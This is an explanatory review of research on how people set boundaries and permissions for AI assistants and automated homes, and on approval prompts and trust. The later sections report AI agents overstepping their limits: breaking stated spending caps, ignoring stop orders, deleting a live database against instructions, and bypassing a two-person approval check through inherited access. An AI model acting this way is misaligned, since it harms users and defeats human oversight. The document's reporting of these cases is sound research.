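| The instruction "don't send money" | An assistant that reads this literally signs up. One that considers why she said it might not. |
| Approval of each sign-up | She catches it if the request mentions the later charge. |

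Ruth can label only the cases someone shows her, stop the machine only in cases that occur while she is watching, and write rules only for cases she foresees. An instruction can cover more cases, but which ones depends on how the machine interprets it. If Ruth had written "don't do anything that could cost me money", the assistant would probably have avoided the trial, but it might also have refused to book a dentist who charges for missed appointments. Of the channels in the table, approval is the most likely to catch the trial, but it works only if the approval request states the trial's terms.

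### Overlooked routes

The best evidence about what rules leave out comes from smart homes, where people with no programming experience write trigger-action rules such as "if it begins to rain, then close the window". Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) note in *AutoTap* that even novices could write such rules in earlier usability tests. But the window rule does not keep the window closed in the rain, because somebody could open it after the rain has started. A second rule has to close the window if it opens while it is raining.

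AutoTap lets people state the result they want, called a property, instead of the steps to reach it. For example, a user can specify that the window should never be open while it is raining. The software then models the sequences of events that could violate this property and writes rules that prevent the violation or quickly reverse it. The window can still open in dry weather.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 78 people online and randomly assigned them to write either rules or properties. Each person attempted 7 of 14 tasks. On every task, a larger share of people succeeded with properties, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Properties helped most when a task needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the curtain cord, which lay on the floor when the curtains were open. Fewer than 5% of people wrote both rules needed to prevent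 this, one for the vacuum starting while the curtains were open and one for the curtains opening while the vacuum was running. More than 55% wrote the single property that covered both cases. When one rule was enough, the two groups often did about equally well.

Properties did not prevent every mistake. Several people specified that open curtains and a running vacuum should "always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtains. In a task that needed either two properties or six rules, everyone missed something.

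Once a person had stated the right properties, the software rarely left a gap. It produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of properties that participants wrote correctly, and it repaired 23 of 25 programs that the researchers had deliberately broken. But it relies on a model of what each device can do and which events the software can control. Its rules can't stop rain, and rules in Ruth's assistant couldn't stop a company from charging a card it already has. To protect her, the software would have to block the sign-up, which it could do only if its model included the fact that trials turn into subscriptions.

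The researchers based the tasks partly on properties that people had asked for in an earlier survey, which probably favoured properties over rules. They also told participants what to want, so the experiment tested whether people could cover every way a known problem could arise, which is easier than knowing all the problems.

### Overlooked objections

People seem to think of different things to forbid depending on how they are asked. In that earlier survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten statements each about their homes, preferably five that should always be true and five that should never be. Half of the participants saw four examples first. About 33% of the statements from people who saw no examples included a condition, as in "the stove should always be off if no one is home", compared with 62% from people who saw them. The examples may have changed only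 how people phrased their wishes. Still, if four examples can change a list this much, the list probably leaves out something that matters to the person who wrote it.

People may also leave out what they take for granted. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 174 smart-home users to describe the purpose of their automations, or of ones they might set up. Comfort and convenience came up in 69% of the answers and home security in 54%, but home safety and privacy each came up in fewer than 6%. The researchers suggest that people want their homes to be safe and private without having to say so. If so, a system that learns only from what people say will miss some of their most important boundaries. However, the researchers asked what people automate, and people might have mentioned safety more often if asked what to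 forbid.

More time and help may not solve this. *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-week study in family homes. Even with extensive support, the families had difficulty identifying what they wanted to automate, apart from social needs. Ruth's task is even less natural, because she has to imagine things she doesn't want and may never have seen.

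### Choosing the wrong form of words

McCall and colleagues also gave the 174 people fill-in-the-blank templates for writing properties, taken from AutoTap and a similar system. When people could pick any of nine templates, most chose one that could express the goal. The share was 91% for lights that should blink only when there was smoke and 71% for lights that should blink for no more than 30 minutes.

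Filling in a template was harder. The researchers assigned the templates, and success ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the template and the goal. One template for keeping windows closed in the rain had two blanks and let people choose between "should always occur together" and "should never occur together". Of those who chose "never", 89% filled in the blanks correctly. Everyone who chose "always" failed, because that version could not express the goal. Overall, 37% succeeded, so more than half must have chosen "always".

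Here, having a choice let people pick a form that could not express what they meant. They were choosing a word rather than a feedback channel, and a designer could have fixed the problem by removing one option. But Ruth could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale by teaching with labelled past emails when her real worry was something that had not happened yet.

Rules can also combine to cause problems that none of them causes alone. If one rule unlocks the door when the owner comes near and another turns off the security camera when the door is unlocked, the camera goes off whenever the owner comes home. McCall and colleagues explained patterns like this to another 273 people, who each studied four patterns and tried to pick which of four sets of rules contained each one. Only 37% found the set in which one rule might trigger another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.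 Many participants said they would sometimes want these patterns, so software that detects one can't assume that the person would want to block it.

### Finding the gap afterwards

People might still find gaps by rereading their rules or noticing when something goes wrong, but rereading is not very reliable. In an online study by Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, 153 people predicted what prewritten rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, and most kinds made the behaviour harder to predict. People are still confused about basic concepts. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, report that people who don't program often misunderstand events, which happen at a single moment, such as when rain starts.

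Marking mistakes after they happen can work better than rewriting the rules. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, asked 30 people to fix five faulty sets of rules in a simulated smart home. They assigned ten people to each of three methods:

- One group edited the rules directly.
- Another marked events on a timeline that should or should not have happened. The software then suggested repairs, and the person picked one.
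- For the third group, the software worked out when mistakes had happened from what people did by hand, such as closing a shade that had just opened automatically. It then suggested repairs in the same way.

In every task except the easiest, at most two of the ten people who edited rules fixed the problem completely. Some tried to stop a blind from opening at night by adding a rule to close it at 10 pm, but the faulty rule could still open it afterwards. People who marked events did significantly better than those who edited rules in three of the five tasks. Marking events took about 11 minutes per task, compared with 5 for editing rules.

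Inferring mistakes from people's actions gave a significant advantage in only one task. It offered little help in two tasks where the occupants were asleep or away when the system misbehaved, because they could not reverse its mistakes. A stop button has the same limitation, which Ruth could partly overcome by reviewing a log each evening and marking actions she had not seen at the time. The log would show the free trial on the day of the sign-up, but she would have to recognise it as a problem before the company charged her.

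The marking tool also showed people a history and wrote the repairs for them, so its advantage did not come from the feedback alone. In 10 of the 100 sessions with the two new methods, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. One participant rejected a repair that would have kept a blind closed, because she thought it would make the blind open more often.

### When experts check the boundary

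Engineers can state a boundary in formal logic, which lets software check exactly whether a plan complies. Researchers often say that people can easily interpret such specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but their own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan it allowed would win the game and keep the team away from its opponents. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that would lose.

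On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50%. People usually recognised valid specifications, but they usually missed it when a specification left room for defeat. The researchers suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer it. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

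The game was new to everyone and little was at stake, so people might do better with rules about their own lives. But Ruth could easily make the same mistake. If she reads "never send money", she will probably imagine the assistant trying to pay a stranger and see that the rule stops it. To find the gap, she would have to look for something bad that the rule allows.

Experts also leave out cases when they write rewards for a machine. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The experts tended to judge each action in each situation separately, but the software maximises the total reward over time. For example, if Ruth's assistant earned a point for every polite reply to a client, each reply would deserve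 its point, but the assistant could score more by prolonging a conversation than by settling the matter.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfitted their rewards. If a designer adjusts a reward until one learning algorithm behaves well, the reward may fail with another. A similar problem could affect an assistant's boundary when the company updates the model behind it. Ruth's boundary might have seemed complete only because the old model never did some of the things the new one does.

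### Having the machine ask

If people can't list every unacceptable case, the machine could help by asking about cases they haven't mentioned. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model ask a person open-ended questions and use the answers to make later decisions. A person writing an ordinary prompt has to explain what she wants without help, and people don't fully know their own preferences. The researchers concluded that asking questions could overcome many of the difficulties with both written prompts and examples.

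Before Ruth's assistant uses her card, it might ask, "Does 'sending money' include signing up for a free trial that will charge you later?" If she says yes, her boundary covers the trial. A more open question, such as "What worries you about sending money?", could bring in more cases. Ruth might answer that she doesn't want to pay for anything she hasn't agreed to, which would also apply to deposits, late fees and automatic upgrades. But the assistant would have to recognise these cases itself, so it would rely more on its own interpretation than with a yes or no answer.

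A language model is a promising source of such questions because it is unlikely to miss the same cases as Ruth. Its training data includes many accounts of free trials and the complaints that follow them. But that data doesn't show that one of her clients is her former husband's business partner, so Ruth would still have to specify, without being asked, that this client may not see her calendar.

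The assistant also has no natural point at which to stop asking. If it raised every possible exception when Ruth set it up, she would give up long before it reached free trials. Questions can also make people too strict, as some participants found when a language model interviewed them about their Bluesky feeds. It may be better to ask when a doubtful case comes up. On the sign-up page, the assistant can read the renewal terms and ask Ruth about the actual charge.

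The wording would matter even then. "May I start a free trial to convert this document?" encourages people to say yes, and the participants in Siu and colleagues' study already approved too readily. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a specification would allow, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, but they did not test either idea. The assistant could show Ruth two versions of her rule. Under one, it would start the trial, which would lead to a charge in two weeks, and under the other, it would look for a program that doesn't need a card.

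## Do permission rules written by users restrain AI agents?

Ruth can decide a question like the free trial when it comes up, let a language model decide for her, or write a standing rule in advance. In August 2026, Yan compared these three approaches with 113 people who did not work in software. The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Most of their rules only required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they usually said yes.

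### Three designs, one simulated day

Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. It attempted 18 actions. The day's task required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading the person's bank transactions and private messages.

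In one group, 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves. For another 44, a language model had compared each action with the task. It let eight required actions run and left the other ten for the person to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up travel time to the airport, fell outside these four categories and ran automatically.

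| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds, including setup |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference, which amounts to about 1.4 more cases of overreach per person over the day, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

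Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, although "never" rules blocked 11 of them. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them. The saving might grow over a longer period, since people would write the rules only once.

### How the overreach got through

The 35 people wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules permitted 15. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. In total, 148 cases went ahead, nine in ten of them with explicit user approval.

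People with standing rules were less protected because they approved prompts more readily, with the highest approval rate of the three groups for all seven actions. Their large number of "ask" rules does not explain the difference by itself, because people in the other two groups also decided every case of overreach at a prompt. If people with standing rules had approved only 40% of their prompts, as people who reviewed every action did, their group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly better than having no rules.

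A selection effect explains only a small part of this gap. The strictest people may have written "never" rules, leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. But even counting the cases that "never" rules blocked, 60% of all the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without much scrutiny after seeing too many, does not fit the results well either, because people who had to answer 18 prompts approved the smallest share. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected and read the prompts less carefully, but Yan did not collect their reasons. The study took about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue could still matter over weeks of real use.

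### "Ask" as a choice of channel

Choosing "ask" replaces a standing rule with a series of later approvals. Yan's participants were therefore choosing a feedback channel for each category, and four times out of five they chose to decide case by case. This makes the study unusually close to a test of user choice. The designer required one group to approve every action. People with standing rules could choose "ask" and approve actions individually, or set a firm rule instead, and they ended up with less protection than the first group.

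Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because one rule for all spending cannot both permit the airport ride and forbid the lounge pass. Before the simulated day, Yan asked people about two examples in each category, such as paying a small fee required by a task and buying an extra they hadn't requested. In 66 of the 140 cases, their answers to the two examples differed, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules.

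The private-information category is harder to explain this way. Both actions in it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Of those who chose "ask", 17 later let the assistant read their private messages and 15 let it read their bank transactions. If everyone had chosen "never" for this one category, the share of overreach the group blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as with model review.

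Nobody knew this when writing the rules, though. Choosing "never" had no downside on the scripted day, but it could make a real assistant much less useful. For example, Ruth's assistant cannot answer her mail if it is never allowed to read it.

People also approved some kinds of actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. "Ask" rules produced 56 prompts for such actions, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing that the insurance cost only $12, or they may have approved by mistake, and the study cannot distinguish the two. A "never" rule would have blocked these actions, which is useful only if people's first answers were better than their later ones.

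### What Yan's comparison leaves open

Yan defined overreach by what the task required, not by what each person wanted. All 31 people with standing rules who saw the prompt about calling the airport approved the call, and they may have wanted it. Yan also checked how well the outcomes matched people's earlier answers about the same actions. Standing rules did 3.3 points worse than model review on this measure, but the interval ran from 10.8 points worse to 4.2 points better. The study is therefore good evidence that people with standing rules let an assistant exceed its task, but weak evidence that their boundary was less accurate by their own standards.

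Another weakness is that Yan did not assign everyone at random. The software randomly assigned the early recruits to the three groups, but later recruits all went into the standing-rules group and made up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points between standing rules and approving every action, and 19.0 between standing rules and model review. Late recruitment therefore probably did not create the result, but that check included only 16 people with standing rules.

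People with standing rules also had an extra setup step, saw fewer prompts and had to use four very broad categories, so the comparison cannot show whether writing their own rules made any difference or how narrower rules would work. No real money or messages were at stake. People felt about equally in control under all three designs.

### Narrower rules

Yan suggests that people might commit themselves more often if a rule could depend on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested ConLeash, a system that offers such rules. For example, when an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, the person can permit searches anywhere in that folder. If the agent later tries to search the person's whole home directory, ConLeash prompts them again. It compares each new action with earlier permissions by where the information comes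 from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. It allows the action automatically only if all four fall within what the person has already permitted.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional interface with "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. They chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited form in the conventional interface. ConLeash could then handle 41.9% of the agent's actions without a prompt. The participants' answers before the trial were good evidence of approval fatigue. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

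Narrower options therefore seem to make people more willing to settle a question in advance. That would help Ruth, who could let the assistant pay her electricity bill each month without letting it pay anyone else. But the comparison of the two interfaces recorded which buttons people pressed, not how much overreach they allowed, so it does not show that narrower rules would have closed the gap in Yan's study.

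Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers, containing 1,435 actions. They judged that 291 of these crossed a boundary the developer had set. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while a language model that reviewed actions in the coding tool Claude Code caught six. In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project but deleted a folder in another. The reviewing model approved this as an ordinary file operation.

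The comparison favoured ConLeash because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to count crossings, while the reviewing model checked for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In Yan's study, a reviewing model compared actions with the assigned task and flagged all seven cases of overreach. How well model review works depends heavily on what the model is given to compare each action with.

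Products give people fewer options than these experimental systems. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they examined tended either to interrupt people frequently or to leave decisions to a model that people could not easily inspect or control. Of the 21 proposed systems they also surveyed, only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others updated their rules from people's decisions but gave people no way to undo the updates. Michael and Roesner also could not find a way to withdraw access to a folder during a session in the desktop agent Claude Cowork.

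### Learning rules from past decisions

Software could also predict what Ruth would allow, so that she wouldn't have to write rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* by recruiting 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of information a tool requested, people could choose to always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it just this once and be asked again next time.

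In Wu and colleagues' study, people chose "always" for an average of 34% of requests and "never" for 11%, so they settled almost half permanently. Only 19% of the rules in Yan's study settled anything in advance. Each request in Wu and colleagues' study named a tool and a type of data, which may have made it easier to commit to an answer than it would be for a category as broad as "private information". But sharing data is also a different decision from spending money or deleting files, and the two studies recruited different people.

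Wu and colleagues then predicted people's permanent decisions using a language model and the choices of people with similar preferences. The predictions were 85.1% accurate overall. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the software made only high-confidence predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests.

For a new user with no past decisions, the software's accuracy was 66.9%. Granting every request would have scored 69%, because people had allowed that share of them. Past decisions on one to four tasks raised accuracy by about 11 points. Even with all the available history, the software granted 15% of the requests that people had said it should never grant.

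The test also left out every request where people wanted the assistant to ask again. These made up more than half of the decisions and probably included many of the difficult ones. An assistant would need to recognise these requests before it could safely automate the rest.

Even an accurate prediction can give poor protection, because people often share too much. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97% of participants shared information at least once that the task did not need, and software that learned from them could repeat their mistakes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If Ruth refuses to send one client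 a calendar invitation, she may object to the time, the client or the idea of the meeting.

### What an approval prompt shows

If most decisions come back as prompts, the wording of those prompts matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

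Eighty people each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People shown a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last version used the same facts to state what the action would lead to, and people approved 24.2%.

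The benefit of the last step is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis. People also took about twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest (a median of 33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests.

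These results suggest that software could also quote a standing rule when asking for approval, even if the rule does not block the action. Before the free trial, for example, Ruth might see her rule against sending money beside the request. The experiment added the restriction and the log together, so it cannot show how much quoting the restriction helps. Clear information is also not always enough. Yan's prompts said plainly that the assistant was asking to read private messages, and many people still agreed.

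### From a stated rule to an enforced one

In Yan's experiment, the software always applied people's rules correctly, because Yan had decided beforehand which category each action belonged to. A real product has to classify actions itself. Yan tested how well a language model could do this from descriptions of the tools an agent might use. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have left alone. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions and blocks to 7%.

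ConLeash translates people's sentences into rules that ordinary software can check. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 constraints that participants wrote. The three failures involved vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". Its rule language also cannot express a time limit such as "for today" or distinguish a colleague from an outside guest. Even if Ruth stated such a rule clearly, the software could not enforce it.

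An instruction is an even weaker restraint if no separate software checks what the agent does. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would act on a warning when booking appointments, filling in forms and doing similar office work. In one task, a user asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei. According to her record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, but another page lists the session as using a hot tub at 40°C. The researchers changed only where a one-sentence warning about the conflict appeared.

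The table gives the share of runs in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed the harmful action, with step-by-step reasoning turned off and with it turned on.

| Where the warning appeared | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78% | 52% |
| In an email from the person requesting the booking | 58% | 16% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting that person | 14% | 2% |
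| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 8% | 2% |

The agent was therefore much more likely to act on a warning in the user's instruction than on the same sentence in an email. Ruth's boundary may have little effect if it is in a message that the assistant reads while working. A general request to check for anything unsafe also helped less than a specific warning. With the general request, the agent still took the harmful action in 55% of runs with reasoning off and 28% with it on.

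But a direct instruction did not always work. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with limits on budgets or entitlements, such as a ban on booking tours above £250. Even when the user stated the limit, a DeepSeek model broke it in 61.0% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% with reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model often treated budgets as negotiable.

In most of the runs where one reasoning model caused harm, it had written down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better in the safety tasks, completing the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs even without a warning. But three of the five versions tested finished only 24% to 66% of the equivalent safe tasks. The budget test did not include these models, so it doesn't show whether they would respect a spending limit.

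Similar failures have happened outside experiments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In 261 of them, a system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another 2025 case, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to make no changes. These counts include only publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

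Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions. When a safety researcher's agent ignored her order to stop deleting her email, she had to go to her computer and end the program. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages.

Requiring approval is safer only if the agent cannot get around it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but the engineer's access let Kiro bypass that check. Kiro deleted and recreated part of a system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If Ruth's assistant used her login, it might likewise be able to approve its own requests or change her "never" to "allow".

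## Does choosing make people trust the result, and should it?

People in Yan's study felt about equally in control under all three designs, although those with standing rules blocked less overreach. Feeling in control is one of four reactions that studies often treat as the same thing:

- Satisfaction is how much Ruth likes the assistant or the way she teaches it.
- Felt control is how far she believes that she decides what it does.
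- Stated trust is what she answers when someone asks whether it is reliable.
- Willingness to rely is what she lets it do, such as paying bills without her checking them.

People who say they trust an assistant may still not rely on it. Ruth might enjoy writing rules, feel in charge and tell a researcher that she trusts the assistant, but still go through her bank statement every evening to check what the assistant has done.

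### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that people trust a machine to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. Ruth may trust her assistant never to pay a new recipient without asking, but not trust it to keep her health information private. If a questionnaire asks only whether she trusts the assistant, her answer mixes the two. To trust the assistant, she must also accept the risk that it could harm her, but participants in many experiments on teaching machines have nothing at stake.

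Trust is warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. If Ruth's trust is warranted, it should fall when her boundary starts to fail. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If Ruth trusts her boundary only because she enjoyed the teaching, and it happens to work well, her trust matches its performance by luck, since she would have trusted a bad boundary just as much.

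Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust based on how a system reaches its decisions from trust based on how it behaves. If ordinary software enforces Ruth's rule about new recipients, she can read the rule and know roughly what it will block. With a filter trained on her labels, she may have only its past behavior to judge by. Her choice of channel could give her better grounds for trust if it leads to a boundary she can inspect. But a designer who gave everyone the same readable rules would provide those grounds too.

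### Control makes people more willing to rely

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would change this. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. People could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

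Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the amount of control hardly mattered:

| Largest adjustment allowed | People who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

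People who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them used it instead of their own worse predictions, not because of their adjustments. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to different methods, and those who could adjust the model freely made larger errors than those who could not adjust it at all.

In the third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that the model had performed well. After learning how large their errors had been, 30% of them chose to use the model with no adjustments in the next round, compared with 12% of people who had not been able to adjust it. This may overstate the effect of control, because the second group had made no predictions of their own and had not seen how inaccurate those might be.

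The model learned nothing from the adjustments, so people weren't teaching it. The effect also occurs with human predictions. In a further experiment, 41% of people used another person's predictions when they could adjust them, compared with 21% when they couldn't. Still, Ruth would probably be more willing to connect her bank account if she could change what the assistant does, and a very small change might be enough. Greater willingness to use the model helped people in these experiments because it predicted better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether a bad model would have been equally popular if people could adjust its predictions.

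### Controls that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One that didn't work was a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity but shuffled them instead. When the feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

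*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. Here, the largest difference between any two arrangements was about 0.13 points.

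One possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider had the real benefit of bringing up new posts. People in the newer study could keep scrolling instead. Only about 30% of those who had a slider used it, and they seem to have felt slightly more in control and therefore slightly more satisfied. In a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also felt more in control than people without one, but they were no more satisfied.

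Choice alone may also raise people's confidence less than psychologists once believed. Earlier research suggested that people feel more likely to win a lottery if they pick their own ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. This is some reason to doubt that Ruth would become overconfident merely because she picked the channel. But she would have good reason to think some channels suit her better than others, so her choice is not much like picking a lottery ticket.

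### Teaching can lower trust

Giving feedback can also make people think worse of a machine. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made mistakes in 18 photographs. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each photograph were correct. One group also had to fix the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and believed that the program was learning from their corrections.

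The people who made corrections gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and said they trusted it less. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes time and makes the mistake easier to remember.

However, the effect on trust may not be reliable. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing that the program learns. Among the 107 people analyzed, some of them from the original study, neither had a significant effect on stated trust or estimated accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered both. People who made corrections did have a more negative view of how the program had changed.

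In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some people corrected the list, which had no significant effect on their trust. Whether or not they gave feedback, people tended to think the program improved over three rounds, while people in the face experiment thought theirs got worse. Both programs were right 80% of the time throughout.

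The researchers suggest that a missed face is an obvious mistake, whereas people can disagree about which words matter and may gradually come to agree with the program's choices. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, Ruth may lose confidence in the assistant when it pays the wrong person, but slowly come to accept its questionable decisions about what counts as private.

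### How these findings can all be true

The studies measured different reactions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to rely on a model, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed, and Honeycutt and colleagues found that people said they trusted a program less. One person could have all three reactions. If Ruth corrects her assistant's drafts every day, she knows how often it makes mistakes, but she may be happy to keep using it because she can fix them before anyone else sees them.

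Some people also saw more evidence of errors than others. Those who adjusted the model's predictions did not learn along the way which ones had been wrong, and those who moved the slider could not easily check whether it worked. People who corrected the boxes had to find every mistake. Control may therefore raise acceptance when mistakes are hard to see, and teaching may lower trust when it makes them obvious. No single experiment has tested this explanation.

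If seeing a machine's mistakes makes people trust it less, that would complicate any comparison of channels. If Ruth labels 100 of her assistant's past actions, she will see most of its mistakes, but if she writes a rule, she may see none. She could then trust the assistant less after labelling, even if the boundary it learned was better. People who are free to choose might also prefer channels that rarely show them a mistake, and so trust the result for a bad reason.

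### Better teaching that people did not notice

In the minigolf study, people were more satisfied when the robot learned better, but this is not always the case. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers randomly assigned them either to rate each attempt from one to five stars or to pick the better of two attempts. Teaching ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

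The robot first got the ball into the cup after an average of 19 attempts when people taught it with comparisons, and 36 when they used star ratings. It hit the cup in 30% of attempts with comparisons and 18% with star ratings. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how successful they thought the robot was, how much they enjoyed teaching it, how they saw the robot, how usable they found the system or how demanding they found the task.

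The two groups used different learning algorithms, so Hindemith and colleagues also tested both without people, using cameras to measure how close the ball came to the cup. The star-rating algorithm did at least as well in this test, hitting the cup in 25% of attempts against 19% for the comparison algorithm. This suggests that people gave more useful feedback when they compared attempts. Many of those giving stars changed their standards, at first rewarding near misses and later only hits.

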